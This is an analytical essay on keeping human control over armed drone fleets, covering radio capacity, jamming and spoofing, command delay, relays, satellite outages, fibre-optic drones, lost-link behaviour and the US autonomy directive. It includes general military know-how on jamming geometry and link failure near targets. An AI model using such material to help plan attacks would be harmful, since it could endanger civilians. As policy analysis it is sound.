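Suppose each of the 20 drones over the villages sends video at 4 Mbit/s and status reports at 2 kbit/s. Together, the video feeds need 80 Mbit/s and the status reports need 40 kbit/s. If the drones share a 20 Mbit/s channel, it can carry all the status reports and five live video feeds, provided the drones compress the video very slightly more. The operator sees the other 15 drones only as symbols on a map.

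A symbol can show a drone's position, heading and battery level, which lets the operator judge whether the drone is following its route, but not whether the lorry below it carries soldiers. Since nobody can watch more than one or two videos closely, five views may be enough if they come from the right drones. But if they always come from the same five, only about one report in four will come from a drone whose video the operator can see.

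The control station could instead switch a view to whichever drone has just reported something. The operator would then see the lorry only from that moment on, and could miss farmers climbing into the back two minutes earlier. The drone could store its video and send the last 30 seconds on request. That is 120 million bits, which would take six seconds to send if all the other views went blank, or 30 seconds at the normal rate.

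Still pictures use less of the channel than video. A good still of 4 million bits takes as long to send as one second of video, so two reports a minute would add little load. But the software determines which moment the operator sees, and a still doesn't show how people are moving. The designer could instead send all 20 views at 1 Mbit/s each. If this is done by halving the height and width of the picture, a lorry that was 80 pixels long becomes 40 pixels long. The operator could probably still tell a lorry from a bus, but not a soldier from a sack.

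Each of these solutions helps only with vehicles that the software has reported. To catch a vehicle that the software wrongly ignored, someone must be watching live video of the right place, and when video is sent at full quality, only a quarter of the fleet provides any.

Adding drones strains the channel further, and the radio can limit a fleet's size before the operator does. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019) argues that a separate link for each drone stops working as a swarm grows because too many messages go out at once. Its design uses a shared channel of about 100 kbit/s for control and another for pictures, which may arrive late. It still keeps a remote-control link to each drone in case of accidents. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on tiny drones, the delay in status reports rises in proportion to the number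 of drones when they all report to one station. A swarm of 49 needed three radios to keep the delay below 26 milliseconds.

### Why the link is weakest near the target

Jamming means transmitting stronger interference over a radio signal so that the receiver can't read it. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares a drone's signal to a song. He says his unit can play something louder, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two voices.

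What matters is how strong the interference is at the receiver compared with the signal. In open air, both weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter twice as far away arrives a quarter as strong. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power and similar antennas:

interference ÷ signal = (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

With the operator 10 km from the drone and the jammer 2 km from it, the interference is (10 ÷ 2)² = 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. The ratio changes as the drone flies. Here it heads straight for a jammer 12 km from the operator:

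| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Interference compared with signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 10 km | 0.04 times |
| 4 km | 8 km | 0.25 times |
| 6 km | 6 km | Equal |
| 8 km | 4 km | 4 times |
| 10 km | 2 km | 25 times |

Whether an order gets through depends on the ratio, on how much interference the receiver can tolerate, which varies widely, and on any hills or buildings that weaken the signal. An enemy has good reason to put jammers near whatever it wants to protect, so the link is most likely to fail where the operator has the most important decisions to make. A rule that a person must be able to stop an attack until the last moment therefore depends on the radio link where it is least reliable.

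The link can fail there even without a jammer. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team whose pilots steered by live video from the drone's camera. Drones began to lose contact near the ground because hills and buildings blocked the signal from an operator up to 10 km away. Pilots sometimes had to let momentum carry the drone the rest of the way. Over the villages, a drone that descends to get a useful side view under a tarpaulin may lose contact behind a barn.

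### Losing commands, pictures or position

Commands, video and satellite navigation reach different receivers, so one can fail while the others still work. In the last row of the table, the jammer is 2 km from the drone but 12 km from the operator's station, where the video arrives. If the drone, 10 km from the station, transmits with the same power as the jammer, the interference at the station is (10 ÷ 12)² = 0.7 times as strong as the drone's signal. Video may therefore keep arriving after the drone has stopped receiving commands. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) shows an image from a Russian drone with an on-screen warning that the command link is lost. In other cases video fails first, because it needs a better signal than short commands do.

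| What fails | What the operator can still do | What the operator can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Watch what the drone does | Stop or redirect it |
| Pictures | Stop or recall the drone | Judge what is in front of it |
| Satellite navigation | Watch and give orders | Rely on the drone's position on the map |

Losing commands and losing pictures both count as a "lost link", and what the drone does next depends on how its designers programmed it.

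Losing satellite navigation is harder to notice. The drone may still obey an order to search a road, but search the wrong one. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study could check a drone's position through its camera. The village operator has no live view from 15 of the 20 drones, so the display could show one of them in the wrong place for some time before the operator noticed.

An enemy can also send a false signal that the drone accepts as genuine, which soldiers call spoofing. The officer who spoke to Laichter and Moroziuk said his unit had posed as the operator of Russian drones and sent them commands. The drone then responds to someone other than the person accountable for it.

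Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Ukraine jams satellite navigation and radio control over Kyiv with two separate systems, but autonomous drones still hit the city. Because jamming stops only the drones that depend on a person, it gives any army a reason to build more autonomous ones. Some designs keep a person involved for part of the attack. A CSDS policy brief (2026) describes interceptor drones that follow a target by themselves, even through jamming, once an operator has locked on to it. The operator chooses the target but may be unable to call the drone off afterwards. That limit is easier to accept when the target is another drone in an empty sky than when it is a lorry approaching a village.

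### How many drones jamming brings down

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of them. About 3 percent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 percent failed because of signals from other drones. In 43 percent of flights, the drone hit its target and exploded.

These are one team's figures from one part of the front, and Jajcay doesn't say how many flights they cover. Commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. But the 31 percent leaves out missions the team refused to fly. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team turned down roughly 30 to 50 percent of all requests. It refused some because of jamming and others because of bad weather or faulty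 drones.

The team's experience also suggests that a shortage of radio channels can limit fleet size, regardless of operators' attention. Up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for its turn. Two drones on the same channel usually meant a crash. An army couldn't have given each pilot 20 drones of this type, however good the pilots were, because there weren't enough channels for each pilot to fly even one.

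Drones have since moved to a much wider range of frequencies, often with digital radios that jump between them, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews. There aren't enough jammers along the front to cover the whole range. Many other drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard now do this, up from about a fifth. Jajcay's 31 percent is therefore a poor guide to losses in late 2026, and the next figure may not last long either. As an analyst told Laichter and Moroziuk, "Any advantage you get is temporary". An army that tests how reliably its operators can reach their drones would have to repeat the test often.

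### How much delay a person can work with

Even a working radio link can delay commands enough to make an operator's control worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 10 people steer a simulated ground robot with a joystick while their commands arrived up to 500 milliseconds late. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity had already changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that people were working harder before their steering got worse. The researchers propose a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds because the brain measurements levelled off there. That limit seems too high, since steering was already worse at 300 milliseconds.

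*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found a sharper limit in 180 simulated drives. Cars stayed in their lane when the picture was up to 150 milliseconds late, but rarely finished the course once the delay passed 225. The driver was a program, and a person might have slowed down, so these exact limits don't apply to people. Real networks can easily be slower. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 100 milliseconds from the operator to the vehicle and 300 back over a wireless network.

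Chen and colleagues' participants drove more slowly to cope with delays of up to half a second. When the delay reaches about a second or more, people tend to make short moves and wait after each one. The threshold varies with how much room they have for error. If sending a command and receiving the picture of its effect takes two seconds in total, 30 short moves add up to a minute of waiting. An operator can stop and wait like this with a drone that hovers, but not with a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving forward.

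A two-second delay hardly matters to a supervisor who has ordered a drone to search a road for the next 10 minutes, because the drone makes the quick corrections itself. *UAV Control and Communication Enabled Low-Altitude Economy* lists requirements that depend on the drone's task. Commands should reach a rescue drone within 40 milliseconds, but they can take a full second to reach a drone that only monitors or collects data. Drones that coordinate closely need to exchange messages in under 10 milliseconds, much faster than any person could react.

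Delay becomes serious again when a supervising operator makes a decision about something that moves. If the picture is two seconds old and the order takes two more to arrive, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second will be 40 metres from where the operator saw it, even if the operator decides instantly. With positions 30 seconds old, as in the mock-town trial, it would be about 300 metres from where it was shown. An operator can allow for this only if the display shows how old its information is.

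### Passing messages from drone to drone

If a hill or long distance prevents a direct link, other machines can relay messages. Molloy describes drones that hover high up and relay messages between units when jamming has disrupted radio equipment on the ground. In a mesh network, any machine can be a relay, and messages can take another route if one machine fails. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* describes Chinese-made mesh modems that link Russian drones.

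Each relay costs capacity. If all the machines share one channel and only one can transmit at a time, a message that makes two hops occupies the channel twice. Each hop also takes time, for which the table assumes 30 milliseconds:

| Hops to the operator | Usable capacity | Live views | Delay in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 Mbit/s | 5 | 30 milliseconds |
| 2 | 10 Mbit/s | 2 | 60 milliseconds |
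| 3 | 6.7 Mbit/s | 1 | 90 milliseconds |

Relays that use several channels lose less capacity, while queues and repeated messages add delay. Over three hops, sending a command and receiving the resulting picture takes a total of 180 milliseconds, close to the point where steering gets worse. A supervisor would barely notice this delay, but would notice having one live view instead of five. The link can still easily carry status reports from all 20 drones. Relays therefore preserve the operator's ability to give orders much better than the ability to see the situation those orders apply to.

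Relaying radio signals through other drones makes the drones depend on one another in ways that a map of symbols may not show. Suppose five drones in a valley reach the operator through a sixth above the ridge. If the operator sends the sixth to look at a lorry, all five may lose contact. A control station should warn the operator before carrying out such an order.

### Satellite links

A satellite can replace a long chain of relays, but its height affects the delay. Traditional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. A command and the returning picture together take about half a second, which is too slow for good steering but acceptable for supervision. For satellites a few hundred kilometres up, such as SpaceX's Starlink, the distance adds only a few milliseconds.

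Starlink's resistance to jamming made it crucial for Ukraine's long-range attack drones and large supply drones, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). But on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had stopped the military version, Starshield, from working above 160 km/h. One corps reported that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h while the drones flew on. At those speeds, a drone covers 300 to 670 metres before its operator can reach it again. A commander quoted in NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* said drones were on their way to Russian targets when their video feeds suddenly stopped.

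A jammer affects the drones near it, but a fault in a shared satellite service can affect a whole fleet at once, wherever the drones are. If all 20 drones over the villages regained contact at the same time and each needed 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last would wait nine and a half minutes.

Ukraine's defence minister said on 24 October that full service had returned after more than a week (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). On 12 November, the president said that a limit of 161 km/h was again affecting the entire front (Reuters, 2026, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*). Four days later, two soldiers said that the caps were still in place (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*), although the president said that SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical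 problem.

It is also unclear who was responsible. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX imposed the October limits at the White House's request. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, denied responsibility and said the use of Starshield was up to the US government. Ukrainian forces say they received no warning. A commander who knew the aircraft, the operators and the enemy's jammers well could have launched drones that day without knowing how fast they could fly before the operators lost control.

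## Fibre-optic links

A drone connected to its operator by a thin glass fibre doesn't need radio or satellites. With one drone, the fibre gives the operator the clearest view and the surest way to stop the drone, right up to the last moment. Fibre is much less suitable for 20 drones, because each needs its own.

### How the fibre works

The drone usually carries its fibre underneath or at the back, on a spool wound at a factory (Braszko, 2025, *Fiber Optic Drones*, written for the US Army's lessons-learned centre). The fibre unwinds and settles behind the drone as it flies, so the drone doesn't have to drag kilometres of it across the fields. Equipment on board turns the camera's pictures into light and sends them down the fibre, while commands travel the other way through the same strand. The fibre carries no electricity, so the drone still relies on its battery, which lasts around 20 minutes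 according to Forces News.

Radio jamming doesn't affect commands sent over fibre, because they travel as light through glass. The fibre doesn't protect satellite navigation signals, which still arrive by radio. However, a pilot with a clear video picture can often steer by roads and rivers.

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so it covers 20 km in 0.1 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds between pictures, more than 300 times as long. Nearly all the delay a pilot notices therefore comes from the camera, the computers and the screen, and a longer fibre makes hardly any difference.

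Fibre also has ample capacity. An ordinary office fibre connection carries 1,000 Mbit/s, enough for 250 video feeds at 4 Mbit/s, whereas the radio channel over the villages carries five feeds. The manufacturer L3Harris (2026) advertises data transfer 10 times faster but does not say what it is compared with. Even 10 times the radio channel's capacity would be enough for all 20 drones.

A drone with this much capacity can send the fine detail that compression would discard. Braszko notes that clearer pictures help operators tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. Hills and walls don't block the signal, so a drone over the villages could descend behind a barn and look at a lorry from the side without losing contact. If there is a gap in the tarpaulin, the operator might then see whether soldiers or vegetables are underneath.

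### From guided missiles to fibre drones

Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) compares fibre-optic attack drones to the TOW, an American anti-tank missile from the Cold War that was steered through a wire. According to Altman's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (2025), Russia began using these drones in spring 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. Large-scale use began that August, after Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region. Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026) explains that those forces depended on a single supply road, which Russia's fibre-optic drones could attack despite Ukrainian jamming.

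Jamming led the Russian and Ukrainian armies to replace the radio link with fibre and keep the operator, although it also gives armies a reason to build drones that need no operator. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers turned to fibre because autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre instead. Their reasons were practical, so better autonomous drones or more expensive fibre could reverse the choice.

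### Length, weight and price

In spring 2025, the commander of a Ukrainian drone team told the Kyiv Independent that most of the team's spools held 10 km of fibre. By January 2026, most units were flying 15 to 25 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). An expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) puts the longest recorded cables at 50 km. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company now sells 100 km reels in Russia, but their sale doesn't show that any drone has flown that far on one.

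The length of the fibre limits the whole path a drone flies, not just its distance from the operator. According to Braszko, drones can't reel used fibre back in. Suppose a drone has 20 km of fibre and the villages are 8 km away. It arrives with 12 km left for searching, but only 4 km if it must also fly home under control. An operator can tell it to land or turn away anywhere along its route, but can bring it home only if enough fibre remains. This limit hardly matters for a one-way attack, but it severely restricts a search.

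Longer fibres also weigh more. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Demonstrate Fiber-Optic Drone Control Systems* lists a coil of up to 10 km at about 2.3 kg. To carry the weight, the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery, which make it slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. A thicker fibre is harder to break but heavier, as the Ukrainian drone unit Taifun notes in *Fiber-Optic Drones* (2025). Braszko adds that the trailing fibre catches the air, so the drone becomes harder to steer as more fibre unwinds.

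The price of a spool of fibre fell from $2,500 to about $500 in two years, DroneXL (2026) reported in March. But between spring and November, the price per kilometre rose from about $4 to $30, according to Financial Times figures that Nikolaev (2026) relayed for Russian state media in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*. At the new price, 20 km of fibre costs $600 instead of $80, and 20 drones each carrying that much could use up $12,000 worth in one flight. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* links the shortage to AI data centres. If the price stays high, drones that need no fibre, including autonomous ones, will become more attractive.

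### How often the line fails

Reports differ on how fragile the fibre is. The Moscow Times (2026) describes it tangling in undergrowth and snapping when a car or an animal crosses its path. Braszko found that fast drones can lay their fibre through forests without tangling, but that circling an object makes a break more likely. Both accounts may be right, since a drone on a fast, one-way flight needs its fibre for only a few minutes, while one that circles or waits leaves it exposed for longer. The village drones would have to circle above roads full of traffic, so their fibre would face some of the worst conditions.

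A fibre can also fail without breaking. DroneXL explains that it sometimes forms a loop that interrupts the video until the loop unwinds.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published an official failure rate. The available figures are estimates by a Ukrainian commander, whom Altman interviewed in May 2025, and by the founder of the drone maker Vyriy, in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*.

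| Who made the estimate | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian commander | Fibre | About 50% hit their target |
| Ukrainian commander | Radio | Share reaching the target can fall to 30% |
| Vyriy's founder | Ukrainian, 10 km spools | Up to 50% reach the target |
| Vyriy's founder | Ukrainian, flights of up to 15 km | 10 to 30% reach the target |
| Vyriy's founder | Russian, flights of up to 20 km | 80% reach the target |

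These numbers are weak evidence of how well the fibre itself works, because a drone that can't be jammed can still fail in many other ways, such as through pilot error or enemy gunfire. The Russian figure comes from intercepted radio conversations, and Vyriy's founder was criticising the quality of other Ukrainian companies' equipment. The commander counted only fully working drones, and his 50 percent is not far above the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved by radio.

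One Ukrainian platoon has built a drone that switches to radio when its fibre fails. DroneXL reports that the backup adds about $60 to the cost and that a manufacturer has made 10 of the drones for military tests. Suppose the fibre fails on 10 percent of flights and jamming defeats the radio on 31 percent, as it did for Jajcay's team. If the two failures were independent, the operator would lose both links on only 3 percent of flights. The real figure would probably be higher, because flying low among trees and buildings makes both links more likely to fail.

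### Can one operator run several?

With an intact fibre, a pilot can watch a lorry until the last second and turn the drone away if a child steps into the road. A pilot using radio may have lost the picture by then. But even with fibre, the pilot can stop the drone only while paying attention to it. *First-Person View Interfaces for Teleoperation of Aerial Swarms* notes that steering by live video takes at least one person per drone.

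Fibre doesn't remove this limit. It would give the village operator 20 sharp views instead of five, but the operator could still watch only one or two closely. Fibre also doesn't let a drone operate by itself for longer, so the cautious estimate of fan-out would remain four drones.

A drone's fibre can also obstruct other drones. Two drones on radio links need only avoid being in the same place at the same time, but a fibre stays where it fell, so another drone can catch on it minutes later. Twenty drones have 190 pairs of lines that might cross. Braszko warns that fibre drones flying too close together can get caught in each other's cables, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

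A planner can reduce the risk by giving each drone its own sector, so that the lines fan out. But the drones then lose much of the flexibility of a swarm. If a drone crashes, its neighbour can't freely take over its zone, and the software can't always send the nearest drone to look at a lorry. A fibre fleet therefore works best with a plan that doesn't need to change much.

The Ukrainian company 3DTech sells a ground station, Hydra, that can connect to five fibre drones. According to dev.ua's *Ukrainian deftech company has developed a solution*, up to three pilots can use it at once and switch quickly between drones while software searches for targets. In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* reported that military units were already using Hydra.

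Several fibre drones can share a Hydra station, but this does not show that one person can properly control five attacks at once. If all five drones attacked together, three pilots could steer only three of them by hand. One person could more easily look after drones waiting on the ground, because a parked drone needs almost no attention. But if a convoy passed all five within a minute, the operator would have five decisions to make at once. 3DTech's figures describe what the station can connect to, and the company has published no test of how well its users judge targets.

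A fleet's fibres can also endanger its operator, because they glint in sunlight and several leading back to one place may reveal where the drones took off. They litter the land too. If 20 drones each used 20 km, one mission would leave 400 km of fibre across village fields and roads. Sutea describes large areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest covered in discarded cable, and the University of Georgia's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons* mentions birds building nests from it.

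### Fibre for part of the way

One fibre can serve several machines if it leads to a relay that controls the others by short-range radio. In a later assessment, the Institute for the Study of War describes Russian plans for a fibre-controlled boat that would relay commands to radio-controlled drones. It also cites a pro-Kremlin blogger's claim that several attack drones can connect to one fibre-controlled relay drone, at a range of up to 50 or 60 km. These are reports of new designs, with no results from regular use.

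A relay helps because it shortens the distance the radio signal has to travel. When the operator was 10 km from a drone and the jammer 2 km from it, the interference was 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. A relay as powerful as the operator's transmitter, placed 1 km from the drone, would reduce the interference to (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.25 times the signal's strength. The signal may then get through, but the advantage disappears as the drone approaches the jammer.

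The operator would also still have only five live views if the drones shared a 20 Mbit/s radio channel to the relay.

When drones share one fibre, a single break can end human control of all of them at once, whereas separate fibres usually leave the operator with most of the fleet. Suppose an operator directs 20 drones and a fibre breaks on one mission in 10. With separate fibres, the operator loses contact with two drones on average, and with more than five on only about 1 percent of missions. With one shared fibre, the average is also two, but the operator loses all 20 on one mission in 10 and none on the rest.

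Other designs put the launch point closer to the target. DroneXL mentions a Ukrainian ground robot that launched fibre drones to reduce their operators' exposure. *This Russian military drone carries six wired spy copters and retrieves them* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a patent for a large drone that spreads six small ones around it on wires. Six short wires might be easier to keep apart than six long fibres from the operator, but a patent doesn't show that the design works.

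A relay or distant ground station also needs its own link to the pilots. RBC-Ukraine reports that 3DTech is testing control of Hydra through Starlink, which would let pilots work far from the telltale fibres. But if Starlink failed, they would lose contact with all the drones connected to that station, even if the fibres were intact.

The table compares the main types of link for a fleet like the one over the villages. The radio figures are those assumed earlier, and the delays exclude the time added by cameras and computers.

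| Link | Jamming | Delay each way | Data | Number of machines | Power to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre | No effect, but the line can break | 0.1 milliseconds over 20 km | Full video from every drone | One line each, and lines can tangle | Surest until the line breaks, but flying home needs spare fibre |
| Direct radio | Worst near the jammer | About 30 milliseconds | Five live views | Limited by shared channels | Least reliable near a defended target |
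| Relay network | Messages may find another route | About 30 milliseconds per hop | Two views over two hops, one over three | Limited by capacity, which falls with each hop | Depends on every relay along the route |
| Satellite | Starlink has resisted it well | A few milliseconds in low orbit, a quarter of a second in high orbit | Video, within the service's capacity | Many, if each can carry a terminal | Works at long range, but one fault can affect the whole fleet |

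## What the machines may do when contact is lost

Any link can fail, so somebody has to decide beforehand what a drone will do when its operator can't reach it. Engineers call this its lost-link behaviour. For an armed drone, this behaviour determines whether an attack after contact is lost still results from a human decision.

Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as lost contact. During the Starshield dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds in Ukraine, drones that turned for home after five seconds of silence would have abandoned their missions each time. With a 30-second threshold they would have carried on, but a lorry can travel 300 metres in 30 seconds.

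### Six things a drone can do

| Behaviour | Human decision it rests on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A planner chose a home point and a safe route | The crew has moved, or the drones lead the enemy to it |
| Wait | A planner expected contact to come back soon | The battery runs out |
| Land | A planner accepted the risk to people below | The drone comes down on a busy road |
| Continue to a point | A planner chose the point, perhaps a hill with better reception | The enemy has reached it first |
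| Finish an approved task | An operator approved this task | The facts have changed since then |
| Choose a new task | Somebody wrote a rule for choosing tasks | Nobody has considered this particular task |

Designers can combine these responses, for instance by having a drone wait for a minute and then fly home. The difference that matters most for human control is between finishing an approved attack and choosing a new target.

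Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples of drones that can keep operating without contact with an operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a target that the operator had selected even after the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying and explode on impact without a radio signal. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

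Outsiders often can't tell which behaviour a drone followed, because a strike looks the same whether or not a person chose the target before contact ended. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating forces, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

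### The American rule on lost communications

For just over ten years, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, had an explicit rule for lost contact. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 text required that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such weapons on unmanned vehicles not select and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone that lost contact could finish its approved attack but could not look for another target.

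This rule is no longer in force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 version and has no clause on lost communications. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the directive within 90 days, but no new text appears to be public.

Much of the 2012 rule survives indirectly in the 2023 directive, which still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets selected by an operator. A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails therefore counts as autonomous, and most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Its removal also changed less than it might seem because the rule had never forbidden approved autonomous weapons from choosing targets.

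The removal does matter if, for example, a software fault makes a semi-autonomous drone attack a new target after it loses contact. The 2012 rule required a design that prevented this. Under the 2023 text, jamming and poor communications count as causes of failure. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which leaves more room to argue about whether the design was good enough.

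The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a link it can't obtain that input, so it must end the attack. But a weapon that loses contact while still within those limits may continue.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that the limit on area is new and rules out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that the 2023 version drops a condition on some defensive weapons. Under the 2012 text, these weapons could skip the senior review only if people were stationed with them who could switch them off by hand after a malfunction. Without that condition, the link matters more, because if it fails, nobody may be close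 enough to an unattended weapon to stop it.

The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. The exemption probably covers a fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target.

### Can a person exercise control in advance?

Limits on time and area are part of a broader argument that a person can control a weapon without being able to reach it:

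1. Before losing contact, a person can foresee the circumstances in which they would refuse an attack.
2. Limits on area, time, type of target and number of attacks can rule out those circumstances.
3. The machine can keep to these limits by itself.
4. The facts behind the person's decision remain true until the limits expire.
5. Therefore, every attack within the limits carries out a human decision, even if nobody can intervene.

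A commander who sends drones against warships on the open sea can foresee most of the reasons for holding fire. Near villages, refugees may unexpectedly start using a road, and the commander can't warn drones that are out of contact.

Limits also vary in how much they rule out. Suppose the operator loses contact with all 20 drones for five minutes, and the drones may attack anything their software reports as a military vehicle. They would report about 10 vehicles in that time, and about nine of those would be harmless if, as in the earlier example, 110 of every 120 reported vehicles are. Allowing only one attack would prevent most of the deaths, but the vehicle attacked would still have an 11-in-12 chance of being harmless. A ban on attacks near houses would protect bystanders even when the software is wrong, but it would not protect the farmer in the lorry.

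Whether a drone can keep to its limits depends on what it can measure. It needs only a clock to obey a time limit, but to stay inside a permitted area it must know its position, and an enemy who jams the command link may jam satellite navigation too. If a drone's position could be wrong by 500 metres, a planner would have to move every boundary inwards by that much. A permitted area of 4 by 4 km would shrink to 3 by 3 km, a loss of 44 percent.

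A limit on the total number of attacks is difficult to enforce when the drones can't communicate, because no drone can track how many attacks the others have made. A planner who wants at most five attacks could instead authorize five specific drones to make one attack each.

Operators can change limits during a mission while the link works. Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, reported in March that its Hivemind software had steered a drone around forbidden areas that changed during the flight. But once contact is lost, a drone can follow only the last limits it received.

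### How quickly an approval goes out of date

The claim that the facts will remain true is the weakest part of the argument when the target can move. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a lorry, and the drone then loses both its link and its view of the lorry. The lorry could be anywhere within a circle that keeps growing:

area = π × (speed × time)²

At 10 metres a second, this gives:

| Time since last seen | Greatest distance | Possible area | Chance of picking the right lorry |
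|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 metres | 1.1 square km | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 28 square km | 3.5% |
| 20 minutes | 12 km | 452 square km | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that similar lorries are scattered at random over the area, averaging one per square kilometre, and that the drone picks any lorry that matches. The exact chances depend on these guesses, but the area grows with the square of the time, so waiting five times as long makes it 25 times as large. The growth is slower if the lorry keeps to roads. On a single road without junctions, it could be anywhere along a 1.2 km stretch after one minute and a 6 km stretch after five.

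This growth also affects which weapons count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive counts missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that the selected target is the only one in the area the missile's sensor searches. The lorry can leave a circle with a radius of 100 metres around its last position in 10 seconds. Enlarging the radius to 600 metres keeps the lorry inside for a minute, but brings in other vehicles and perhaps some houses.

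A drone that keeps the lorry in view doesn't have to guess which lorry the operator meant, but the approval can still go out of date because the lorry's surroundings change. If the nearest houses are 1,200 metres away, a lorry travelling at 10 metres a second could reach them in two minutes. An attack that takes 40 seconds would have to start within 80 seconds of the approval to finish before then. An army could program an expiry time calculated this way from the lorry's fastest plausible speed, but it wouldn't protect a family that the lorry stopped to pick up after 20 seconds.

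A fixed radar in a desert will be in the same place after five minutes or five hours, and its transmissions help a weapon to recognise it. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radars by itself as early as the 1990s, according to Just Security. Approval to attack such a radar may remain sound for hours, whereas approval to attack the lorry may be sound for only a minute. It still shouldn't last indefinitely, because people can arrive at the site and the radar's crew can surrender. A mobile radar is more like the lorry because it can leave.

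Control in advance is therefore reasonable for some targets, and a general rule allowing or forbidding it would ignore the differences between them. The hardest cases are those where the target is well defined at first but gradually becomes less so. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it's unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them individually.

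The directive's definitions suggest that it should not do so without a new decision. They allow an operator to select a particular formation of tanks, but not a class or model of tank. Once the formation has broken up, a swarm that can't tell that formation's tanks from others is in effect searching for a class of tank.

### Approvals and recalls within a group

A group of drones can pass an approval from one drone to another, which helps if the original drone crashes. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a lorry by drone 7, which then loses contact. If drone 12 takes over, it has to find a lorry it may never have seen. It may also arrive later or carry a larger explosive, so the operator's judgement about the likely harm may not apply to it.

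Drone 7 may also still be flying. If it has only lost contact with the group, both drones could attack under one approval. A designer could reduce this risk by allowing drone 7 to attack only in the first 30 seconds and drone 12 only in the next 30. But drone 12 would still have to determine whether drone 7 had already struck, or it might hit people who had come to help the wounded.

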